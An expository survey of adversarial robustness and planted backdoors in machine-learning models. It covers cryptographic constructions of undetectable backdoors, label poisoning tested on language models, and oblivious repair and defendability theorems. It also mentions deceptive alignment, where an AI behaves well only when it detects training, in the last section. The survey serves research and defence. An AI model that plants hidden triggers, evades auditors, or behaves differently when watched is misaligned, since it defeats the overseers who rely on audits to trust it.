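
### Trained image classifiers under attack

A claim that a model resists efficient attackers is hard to prove but easy to refute. Garg and colleagues define this resistance by a game in which a challenger trains the model, draws a test input and checks whether the attacker's changed version fools the model. Public leaderboards work similarly. RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 alone at the usual limit of 8/255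 on the change to each colour value.

These models are still easy to fool on many images. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten of them, from a baseline to a leading model of 2023, and their accuracy under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with much more computation and synthetic training data.

Ordinary research models do less well. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FTA2C, another recent defence, on a medium-sized network. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84–86% without an attack, 60–62% under a single-step attack and 48–50% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 57–61% without an attack and 22–26% under AutoAttack.

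Robustness falls quickly as perturbations grow. For a small network with standard adversarial training, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, the last of which is barely better than guessing.

On the remaining images, AutoAttack fails either because no adversarial example exists or because it can't find one. Only the second case would be a computational defence. In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small networks, fast attacks found adversarial examples whose distance from the original image was within a few percent of the shortest possible, which leaves little room for hidden ones. Exact solvers can't handle large networks, so the gap there could be bigger. A dishonest trainer can also create a gap deliberately by planting adversarial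 examples that only the trainer can find. But no known evidence suggests that ordinary training produces a gap like the one in the signed task.

### Where inputs can carry signatures

Natural images have no signatures, but some systems could require them. In practice, the verifier would already have the trusted keys, so the input would not need to include them in an error-correcting code. The verifier would then reject any input with changes of any size made after signing.

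| Input | Who signs it | What the signature can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The camera | A misleading scene, such as a traffic sign with stickers on it |
| Program checked by a malware detector | The publisher | A malicious publisher or a stolen key |
| Safety message between cars | The sending car | False readings from a faulty or hacked sensor |
| E-mail checked by a spam filter | The sender's mail server | A spammer who owns a mail server |

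The defence works best when the attacker can reach the data only between the signer and the model, as with a medical scan on its way from the scanner to a diagnostic system. It doesn't help when the attacker creates the input, as is usual with spam and malware. It also rejects data that has been changed harmlessly, such as a compressed or cropped photograph, unless a trusted program makes the change and signs the result.

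The signing device can fail too. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer showed that its multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture taken with another camera. This did not require forging a signature, so the hardness of forgery gave no protection.

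## Planted backdoors and the limits of auditing a model

A dishonest trainer can also use signatures against a model's users by building a signature check into the model. The trainer can then change the model's answer on any input by signing that input, which nobody else can do. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it also needs to know whether the company can get any application approved by altering a few digits of the requested amount. The company might sell this service to applicants.

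### What undetectable means

Let Train be the honest training procedure. A backdoor for Train consists of two polynomial-time algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the training data and produces a model and a secret key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance γ of x to which the model gives the opposite answer.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data, the models produced by Backdoor are computationally indistinguishable from those produced by Train. It is *black-box* undetectable if this holds for tests that can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and *white-box* undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive the model's full description, including every weight. In both cases, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one, since a test could otherwise distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

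Goldwasser and colleagues give three constructions, the last with only a sketch of the proof:

| Honest training procedure | Auditor's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features: one hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers |
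| One hidden layer of random ReLU units with a trained threshold | All weights | Finding a small clique hidden in a random graph is hard |

### A check that queries cannot find

A simple checksum illustrates the first construction. The attacker divides the input bits into 128 groups and chooses a secret bit for each group, which specifies whether the number of ones in that group must be odd or even. The attacker then adds a circuit to the network that checks these conditions. If every group passes, the circuit overrides the network and outputs the value of one designated input bit. Otherwise, the network's output is unchanged.

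A given input passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Someone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass, and choose the answer, by flipping at most 129 of its bits. An auditor who submits a million inputs triggers the circuit with probability at most 3 × 10⁻³³, and this bound holds without any unproved assumption. But anyone who reads the weights can find the secret bits and use the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. The network contains only the public verification key. It reads one part of the input as a message, one bit as the desired answer, and another part as a signature on both. If the signature is valid, the network gives the desired answer. With 512-bit signatures, the trainer has to change at most 513 of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture.

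An auditor who has the weights may notice the signature check, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. But even that auditor cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Collecting inputs the trainer has already signed doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

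### Secret directions in random weights

The other two constructions hide the key in numbers that honest training draws at random. With random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a random Gaussian vector and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. If g·s = 3.5, adding s to the input advances the cosine by three and a half turns, which reverses its sign. Every hidden unit changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum does too, and the label flips. This works for any output weights, as long as the original sum is not extremely close to zero. With 10,000 input coordinates, s can have as few as 100 non-zero coordinates and a length of 20.

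The planted weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of s, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In all perpendicular directions they are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Anyone who could efficiently tell the planted vectors from Gaussian ones without knowing s could also solve the lattice problems in the table. The trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who verifies the data and every step of the computation would still miss the backdoor. However, the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to activate the backdoor can subtract one version from the other to get s.

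In the ReLU construction, the classifier outputs yes if the average of many units max(0, g·x) exceeds a threshold. The planted vectors g vary more than usual along a secret direction with few non-zero coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input x spreads out the weighted sums g·x, which raises the average and can turn a no into a yes, but not the reverse.

### Which certificates this rules out

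Suppose that an honest training procedure always produces robust models, but that an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor, producing models that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones. Any efficient audit must then accept honest and backdoored models with almost the same probability. The backdoored models are not robust, because every input to them has an adversarial example. An efficient audit that accepts at most 1% of backdoored models therefore accepts at most about 1% of honest ones, and one that never accepts a vulnerable model accepts almost no honest ones.

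Goldwasser and colleagues write that this reasoning applies to every robust training algorithm that anyone may develop. This is true for auditors who can only query the model. For auditors who have the weights, it applies only to training procedures that have a white-box undetectable backdoor, and some have none. For example, Salman and colleagues trained an MNIST network to suit a relaxation, and the best triangle relaxation certified about 83% of test images. If a backdoor gave every image an adversarial example within the certified radius, the relaxation would certify none. Running this verifier, though slow, would therefore expose the backdoor.

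Several kinds of certificate remain possible even where the argument applies:

- *Exhaustive proof.* An auditor who is not limited to polynomial time can search the whole perturbation set.
- *A short proof that is hard to find.* A trainer who has spent more than polynomial time on finding a proof of robustness can hand it over with the model, and the auditor can check it quickly. A polynomial-time trainer whose random choices are all visible in the model cannot do this, because the auditor could then construct the same proof without help.
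- *Control of training.* A client who supplies the random numbers and verifies the computation doesn't need to recognise a backdoor in the finished model.
- *A certificate for another classifier.* Randomized smoothing uses only queries, but it certifies the vote over noisy copies, not the model that the trainer delivered.

### What the key is worth

The white-box version of the argument needs a training procedure whose honest models are robust, and random Fourier features probably don't qualify. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) measures the *strength* of a backdoor by comparing what the key holder can achieve with what the best efficient attacker can achieve without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. The paper reports that the strength of the random Fourier features backdoor is below 1, because an efficient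 attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. It credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

A short calculation suggests that an attacker could flip an honest model's label by trying a few directions. If an input moves a distance r in any direction, the correlation between the old and new values of an honest random feature is e^(−2π²r²), which is about 0.7% for r = 0.5. With random output weights, a move of that size would flip the label about half the time. The key has a length of at least 2, which is at least four times that distance.

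An efficient attack of this kind must succeed about as often on honest models as on backdoored ones, because anyone can check whether it succeeded, and a difference in success rates would reveal the backdoor. The honest models are therefore not robust at this distance either, so the theorem does not provide a robust model with an indistinguishable backdoored counterpart.

The ReLU construction seems to have a similar weakness. For inputs of length 1, the average of the hidden units is about 0.4. If the planted vectors have twice the usual variance along s, and s has length 1, adding 2s to an input raises the average to about 1.2. Multiplying the input by 3 has the same effect, also moves it a distance of 2, and doesn't require the key. The remaining advantage of using the key is that it changes only a few coordinates.

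The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem. If the original model is robust, nobody without the key can efficiently find an adversarial example for the backdoored one. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code is unreadable, could hide the signature check. But the standard guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function, and a backdoored model differs from its original on signed inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same two definitions of undetectability and builds white-box backdoors from obfuscation. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the honest models in that construction must also contain obfuscated circuits, and the method is far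 from practical.

### Models that even unlimited tests cannot tell apart

Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors that resist tests with unlimited computing time. They measure how close the distributions of honest and backdoored models are by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 1%, any test will flag backdoored models at most one percentage point more often than honest ones.

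Their adversarial examples are the reverse of the usual kind. For any input x, the key gives a distant input x′ that the model maps to almost the same output. Such pairs can cause false matches or missed alarms in systems that compare a model's outputs. The theorem doesn't limit certificates of ordinary robustness, which concern small changes that alter the answer. It covers networks that meet three constraints:

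1. The first layer multiplies the n input values by a random Gaussian matrix with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
2. The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values.

The second constraint excludes ordinary ReLU units, which turn all negative numbers into zero, but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor, often 0.01. It also excludes later layers that reduce the number of values, so it rules out most classifiers that end in ten class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues instead tested an embedding model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.

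The key is a random vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1. For each row of the matrix, the trainer can draw a Gaussian vector and correct it so that its product with z is almost 0. For example, if z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the drawn vector is (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 1.4), the product is 1.6. Subtracting 0.4z gives (0.5, 0.6, −0.9, 1.0), whose product with z is 0. With a million inputs, the product is typically about 1,000, so the correction changes each entry by only about 0.001. The first layer then maps x and x + z to almost the same values, and the later layers cannot increase the difference by much.

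The distance between x and x + z is √n, or 1,000 for a million inputs, but in a picture this changes each pixel by only one brightness level. Adding 50z instead makes the change visible and increases the bound on the distance between the outputs by only a factor of 50.

The trainer draws each product at random from a tiny range around zero, about √n × 2^(−n/m) wide. If the products were exactly zero, an unlimited search could reveal the backdoor, because an honest matrix almost never has a vector z with that property. But there are 2ⁿ possible vectors z, enough that an honest matrix also has some whose products all fall in the tiny range. An auditor who finds one therefore learns almost nothing about whether somebody planted it.

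Planting slightly favours matrices that have many such vectors. The main step of the proof shows that the number of these vectors varies little from one matrix to another, which bounds the total variation distance by √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For m = 1,000 rows and n = 1,000,000 inputs, √(m/n) is about 3%.

A simple test, summing the squares of all the matrix's entries, comes close to this limit. The correction nearly removes one direction from each row, which lowers the sum by about 1,000 on average. In an honest matrix the sum is about a billion, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. If half of all models have a backdoor, guessing from the sum is right about 50.4% of the time. An auditor who knew that 10,000 models were either all honest or all backdoored could add up their sums and be right about 87% of the time. The white-box constructions of 2022 leave a negligible advantage,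 but only against polynomial-time tests.

### How strong the backdoor is

An attacker without z has to find two inputs that the model maps close together. By the second constraint, the matrix must then map their difference, a vector of whole numbers, to almost zero. If the matrix had a single row and the vector's entries had to be 1 or −1, the task would be to split n numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a vector nearly as good as z. For a million inputs and 1,000 rows, z reduces the products to about 10⁻³⁰¹ of their typical size, while the best known efficient algorithm only reduces them to about 3%.

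The strength here is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient attacker can reach without the key, divided by the largest distance that the key holder ever gets. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it is at least a constant times

α^ℓ × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2 + c) × κ^(ℓ − 1)),

where ℓ is the number of layers, α is the slope of the leaky units, and c is any positive constant. κ is a limit on how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions.

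If n = 1,000,000, m = 1,000, ℓ = 32, α = 0.01 and κ = 2, then 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹. The slopes reduce this by a factor of 10⁶⁴, the uneven stretching by a factor of about 10⁹, and the remaining terms by at most 10⁶ if c is ½ or less. Ignoring the constant, the bound is still above 10²²⁰.

The theorem is uninformative for small models. The embedding model had 784 inputs and 256 rows, for which 2^(n/m) is about 8 and the formula gives less than 1. In a separate test with 100 inputs and 10 rows, the matrix mapped the planted vector to a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other algorithms found a vector that the matrix mapped to a length of 0.03. This backdoor is much stronger than the theorem allows, because the trainer made the products so small that matrices without a planted vector rarely have a matching one. A test with unlimited computing power could therefore detect the planting.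 Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it.

An exact verifier would not help distinguish honest from backdoored models covered by the theorem, because it would find colliding inputs in both. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing which inputs collide. This knowledge also has an honest use. A trainer could prove ownership of a model by revealing z and letting anyone compare the model's outputs on z and on the all-zero input.

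### Planted backdoors and worst-case triggers

Wurm's result that deciding whether a network has a trigger is Sigma-2-P-complete concerns the worst case. It does not rule out a fast detector that catches every backdoor a trainer could plant and fails only on contrived networks. The undetectability theorems do rule out such a detector for the models they cover, because every efficient test does little better than guessing whether a randomly drawn model came from the honest or the backdoored training procedure. But these theorems need stronger assumptions and apply to far fewer kinds of network.

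An auditor with an oracle for NP problems could quickly find the secret direction in the random Fourier features construction by searching for a vector whose inner products with all the weight vectors are close to half-integers. Such an oracle would not be enough to solve Wurm's problem quickly unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay statistically undetectable even if P = NP, because the bound on total variation distance does not depend on any conjecture. But the key would then give its holder no advantage, because anyone could find colliding inputs without it.

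## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A client who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can sometimes repair the model anyway. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes procedures that remove any backdoor and do little harm if there is none. A co-author of the 2022 theorems on undetectable backdoors, Or Zamir, has compared this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

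The idea comes from 1980s research on faulty programs. For example, suppose that the true labels follow a linear function f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that a dishonest trainer delivers a model M that is wrong on some inputs. To find f(x), the client draws a random input r and computes M(x + r) − M(r). The client repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common result.

For example, let the inputs be pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 10, let f = 2x₁ + 5x₂, and do all arithmetic modulo 11. At x = (3, 4), the correct output is 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The trainer's model outputs 0 there and is correct on the other 120 inputs. If the client draws r = (9, 5), then x + r = (1, 9). The model outputs 3 at x + r and 10 at r, and 3 − 10 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11. The result is wrong only when r is (0, 0) or (3, 4), because the client then queries the model at x itself.

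Now suppose that M is wrong on 1% of a much larger set of inputs. Both r and x + r are uniformly random, whatever x is, so each is a corrupted input with probability 1%. A single vote is therefore wrong with probability at most 2%. The majority of 11 votes can be wrong only if at least six are, which has probability at most

462 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁵ + smaller terms ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 37 million. This holds even if the attacker knows the procedure and chooses x.

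Randomized smoothing also takes a vote, but only over points near x. An attacker can corrupt a small ball around x and control that vote without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy. Here the queries are spread over all inputs, so the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of those inputs, which the client would notice when measuring accuracy.

### What counts as a repair

Goldwasser and colleagues require a repaired model to be essentially independent of the attacker's choices. For each data distribution, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models in advance, such as the models that honest training would produce. The repaired model must behave almost exactly like a random clean model, whatever sufficiently accurate model the client starts from. It doesn't have to be right on every input, and it may have adversarial examples if clean models have them.

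The repair must also be much cheaper than training a new model, since otherwise the client could simply discard the old one.

The client can check that the supplied model is accurate by testing it on trusted examples. The procedures also need the true labels to have a known structure, such as being nearly linear, and in general the client has to assume this. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because if every label were chosen by a coin flip, the other labels would contain no information about the label of x, and the client could not correct that label if it were false.

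### Repairing a whole model

A *global* repair produces a complete clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for functions of n coordinates that are each 1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. The majority of three coordinates, for example, is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The weights are called Fourier coefficients. A function is τ-heavy if all its non-zero coefficients have absolute value at least τ, so this one is ½-heavy.

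Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, so an attacker who changes 1% of the labels can move it by at most 0.02. The four coefficients of the majority function still have an absolute value of at least 0.48, and all the others have an absolute value of at most 0.02. An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds the large coefficients by querying the model, without checking all 2ⁿ products. The client keeps only the list of products and estimates their coefficients again from trusted examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list, so the result does not depend on the attacker's choices.

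The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly random and that the supplied model and the true labels are both at a mean squared distance of at most about τ² from a τ-heavy function. Under these assumptions, even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of telling the repaired model from a clean one.

This method covers decision trees of small depth, which test one variable at a time until they reach a leaf with a label. For trees of depth log₂ n, repair takes polynomial time, whereas a standard algorithm for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or 10³⁰ for n = 1,000. However, the supplied model must be wrong on at most about one input in n², or one in a million for the same n.

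### Repairing one answer

A *local* repair gives a clean answer for one input at a time, as in the linear example. The same trick works for polynomials modulo a large prime, as Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explain in notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the inventors of the repair method. The client draws a random b and queries the model at x + b, x + 2b, x + 3b and so on. Each of these points is uniformly random. Along the line through them, a polynomial of degree d depends on a single variable, so d + 1 values determine it. For degree 2,

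f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b).

A degree-2 polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 500,000 coefficients, but one vote takes only three queries to the model. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, the vote is wrong with probability at most 3%.

When the inputs are real numbers, they usually fill a bounded region, and x + r may lie outside it, where the client knows nothing about the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through x so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed in the region. They fit a straight line through the model's answers at the two points and take its value at x, then repeat this many times and use the median of the values.

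Choosing the points evenly along the line would not work. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, centred at x, half of the chosen points would be within ½ of x. The ball of radius ½ around x makes up only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the region's volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing accuracy. Points with the correct distribution are typically about 0.99 from x.

Small errors in the model's outputs grow because both points are far from x and close to each other. If the points are at distances 0.98 and 0.99 from x and the outputs are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the result at x is off by about 0.2. In n dimensions, errors grow by a factor proportional to n.

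The table gives the conditions for an answer within δ of the clean one, or for a clean model in the first row.

| True labels are close to | Repair | Error allowed in the supplied model | Advantage over learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A τ-heavy function of bits | Whole model | Mean squared error of about τ² | Polynomial instead of n^(log n) time for trees of depth log₂ n |
| A linear function of n real numbers | One answer | δ/(20n) on most inputs | Number of queries doesn't depend on n; learning takes at least about n examples |
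| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer | δ divided by about (nd²)^d on most inputs | Number of queries grows only with d; learning takes about n^d examples or more |

In the basic linear method, the attacker can still place the answer anywhere within the margin δ. If the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious, a refined method uses some trusted examples to remove any systematic bias. It also lowers the error growth factor from n to about n^0.9.

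### A game about one suspicious input

These repairs use only queries. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender with the model's full description can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define a game for any class of yes/no functions.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
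2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the class that gives the opposite answer at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender must say which. To help with this, the defender can draw more random inputs and run the function on them.

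The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. For yes/no functions, recognising a trigger is equivalent to repairing the answer. A defender who recognises a trigger can reverse the model's answer, and a defender who can compute f(x) can flag the input whenever the model's answer differs from it.

The attacker must choose f before seeing x*, and this order matters. For example, suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could make f return yes only at x* and f* only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns yes on one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was. Under the actual rules, f* has to return yes at x* in almost every case,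 and a random input almost never gets that result, so the defender wins easily.

### Defence by learning

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on d, the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy fails with a probability proportional to dε, capped at ½, the failure rate of guessing. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

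The defender relearns the function from the function's outputs. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the received function, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the function's output on the suspicious input, the defender reports a trigger.

Suppose d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Each sample then has about 20,000 inputs and about an 82% chance of containing no altered ones. In that case it is a clean sample of f, and a known prediction method can use it to predict f on a random new input with an error probability of at most d/20,000, or 0.05%. With enough votes, the whole strategy fails with probability at most about 0.15%.

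Conversely, suppose the data is uniform on d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker picks a random labelling and reverses the label of x*. This changes 1/d of the labels, and the result looks like any other random labelling, so the defender can only guess.

The prediction method takes exponential time in general, but if a class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. The learner needs polynomially many examples, and if ε is small enough, most samples of that size contain no altered input. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy works whenever ε is below one over some polynomial. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

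The converse fails for a contrived class of 2ⁿ random functions. Any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal choice of f*. But no efficient learner can predict a random function. This example requires a giant table of random values that every algorithm can read. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the table.

### Obfuscated circuits and shallow leaves

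Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that if two circuits of similar size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. To build f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which computes the same function everywhere except at x*, stores the opposite answer for x* separately, and obfuscates the whole circuit. Two comparisons show that an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guess:

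- A version with the punctured key and the *correct* answer stored at x* computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
- Replacing the correct answer with the opposite one also makes no visible difference, because the function's value at x* looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the punctured key.

The attack changes the answer on a single input, so making ε small doesn't help. A defender with the original key could compute the correct answer and immediately recognise the trigger.

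Decision trees are an encouraging case. When inputs are uniformly random bits, the defender only has to run the tree once and report a trigger if the path to the leaf is unusually long. For trees with 1,000 leaves and a limit of 20 tests, a random input reaches a leaf beyond the limit with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If f and f* both classified x* within 20 tests, the two paths would fix at most 40 bits, and the trees would disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs. An attacker who must keep the disagreement below that fraction therefore needs x* to reach a deep leaf in at least one tree. A random x* rarely reaches a deep leaf in f, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*.

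This defence examines how the model reaches its answer and needs no sampling or learning. A similar defence for Boolean formulas might check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of values. But Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input even though each of its gates receives every combination with probability at least 1/8.

One central open problem in the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda is whether some *natural* class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Decision trees do not settle this, because nobody knows whether they are efficiently learnable from uniformly random examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth, which are not efficiently learnable if a certain problem about cube roots in modular arithmetic is hard. Another question in the agenda is whether backdoors would be easier to detect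 in models that consist of a small circuit on top of less well understood parts. They might be, since most encryption needs large circuits.

### When a correct answer is easier than an alarm

Recognising an attack and repairing the answer are no longer equivalent when a question has many valid answers. Two good translations of a sentence can differ, so a defender who produces one can't conclude that the model was attacked just because it produced another.

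A fixed defence publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs before the attack. An active defence can do more work on its answers after it receives the attacker's inputs. Gluch and colleagues construct generative tasks where this difference matters. Their paper concerns adversarial inputs to a model that the defender trained, not planted backdoors. An earlier version, by Gluch and Goldwasser alone, presented the result as a gap between mitigation and detection.

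In one task, a defender who trains on K examples and uses about √K more during the attack can withstand attackers who use about K examples. No defence that stays fixed after training on K examples can withstand attackers who use even a little more than √K. For K = 1,000,000, the first defender needs about 1,000 extra examples, ignoring constants. A second task has a similar gap in computing time.

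The proofs assume several strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. They show that extra work when the model is used can make a defence possible, but the tasks are artificial.

### Backdoors planted through labels

A client who verifies every step of the training computation can still receive a backdoored model if the training data are poisoned. Kaneko studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and a successful attack makes the model follow this rule on new inputs.

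Training is then a learning algorithm for the secret rule. Someone who trains a model on examples labelled by the rule can predict the label of a new input by checking whether it activates the backdoor. So a backdoor planted this way can't use a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. It can use a learnable rule, but the defender can then recover that rule by rerunning the training on labelled examples.

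Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of its numbers, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In the easy version, the sum included only one number, in a secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The table gives results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

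| Rule | Attacker's model on new inputs | Attacker's model on its training inputs | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 90–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 82–87% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones. Sixteen weights are too few for cryptographic security, so this failure reflects the limits of gradient-based training and does not show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

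The theorem assumes that the defender has a representative set of labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain in practice. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if a text contained every phrase in a secret set of up to ten. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. When the defender had to find likely triggers with an existing search tool, most runs with ten phrases failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

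Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, not about detecting or removing a backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. When a defender has no examples of the trigger, Kaneko thinks the natural response is to repair the model without detecting the backdoor.

### How far this is from deep networks

None of the repair theorems covers an ordinary image classifier or language model. They apply only when inputs come from a simple known distribution, such as uniform bits or uniform points in a convex region, and the true labels are close to a function with a simple formula. Nobody knows how to compute the label of one photograph from the labels of a few random ones. Even if the labels were a linear function of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, the basic method would require the model to be about three million times as accurate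 as the repaired answer.

The defendability results also give little protection to large networks, because these have a high VC dimension. For a network with ten million weights, even a defender with unlimited computing power fails in the worst case against a backdoor that alters more than about one input in ten million. The obfuscation result also applies to efficient defenders of networks, since networks can simulate circuits. However, its proof lets the attacker choose an original function that looks random, so it doesn't show that defence is impossible for a network whose original version was honestly trained to classify photographs.

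The learning-based defence suggests a practical procedure of training several new networks on the suspect model's outputs for ordinary inputs, then comparing their votes with its output. No theorem guarantees that this works for deep networks, and it may take as much computation as the original training.

This approach is also less convincing when no human attacker planted the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is in training. Ordinary training would have produced this behaviour, so training again might reproduce it. They therefore hope for more defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model reaches its answer.

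Alam and Saalmann list two open questions about self-correction. They ask what mathematical structure a task needs before repair is possible, and whether natural language has any useful form of the property behind the linear example, where the answer to a chosen question follows from the answers to random ones.
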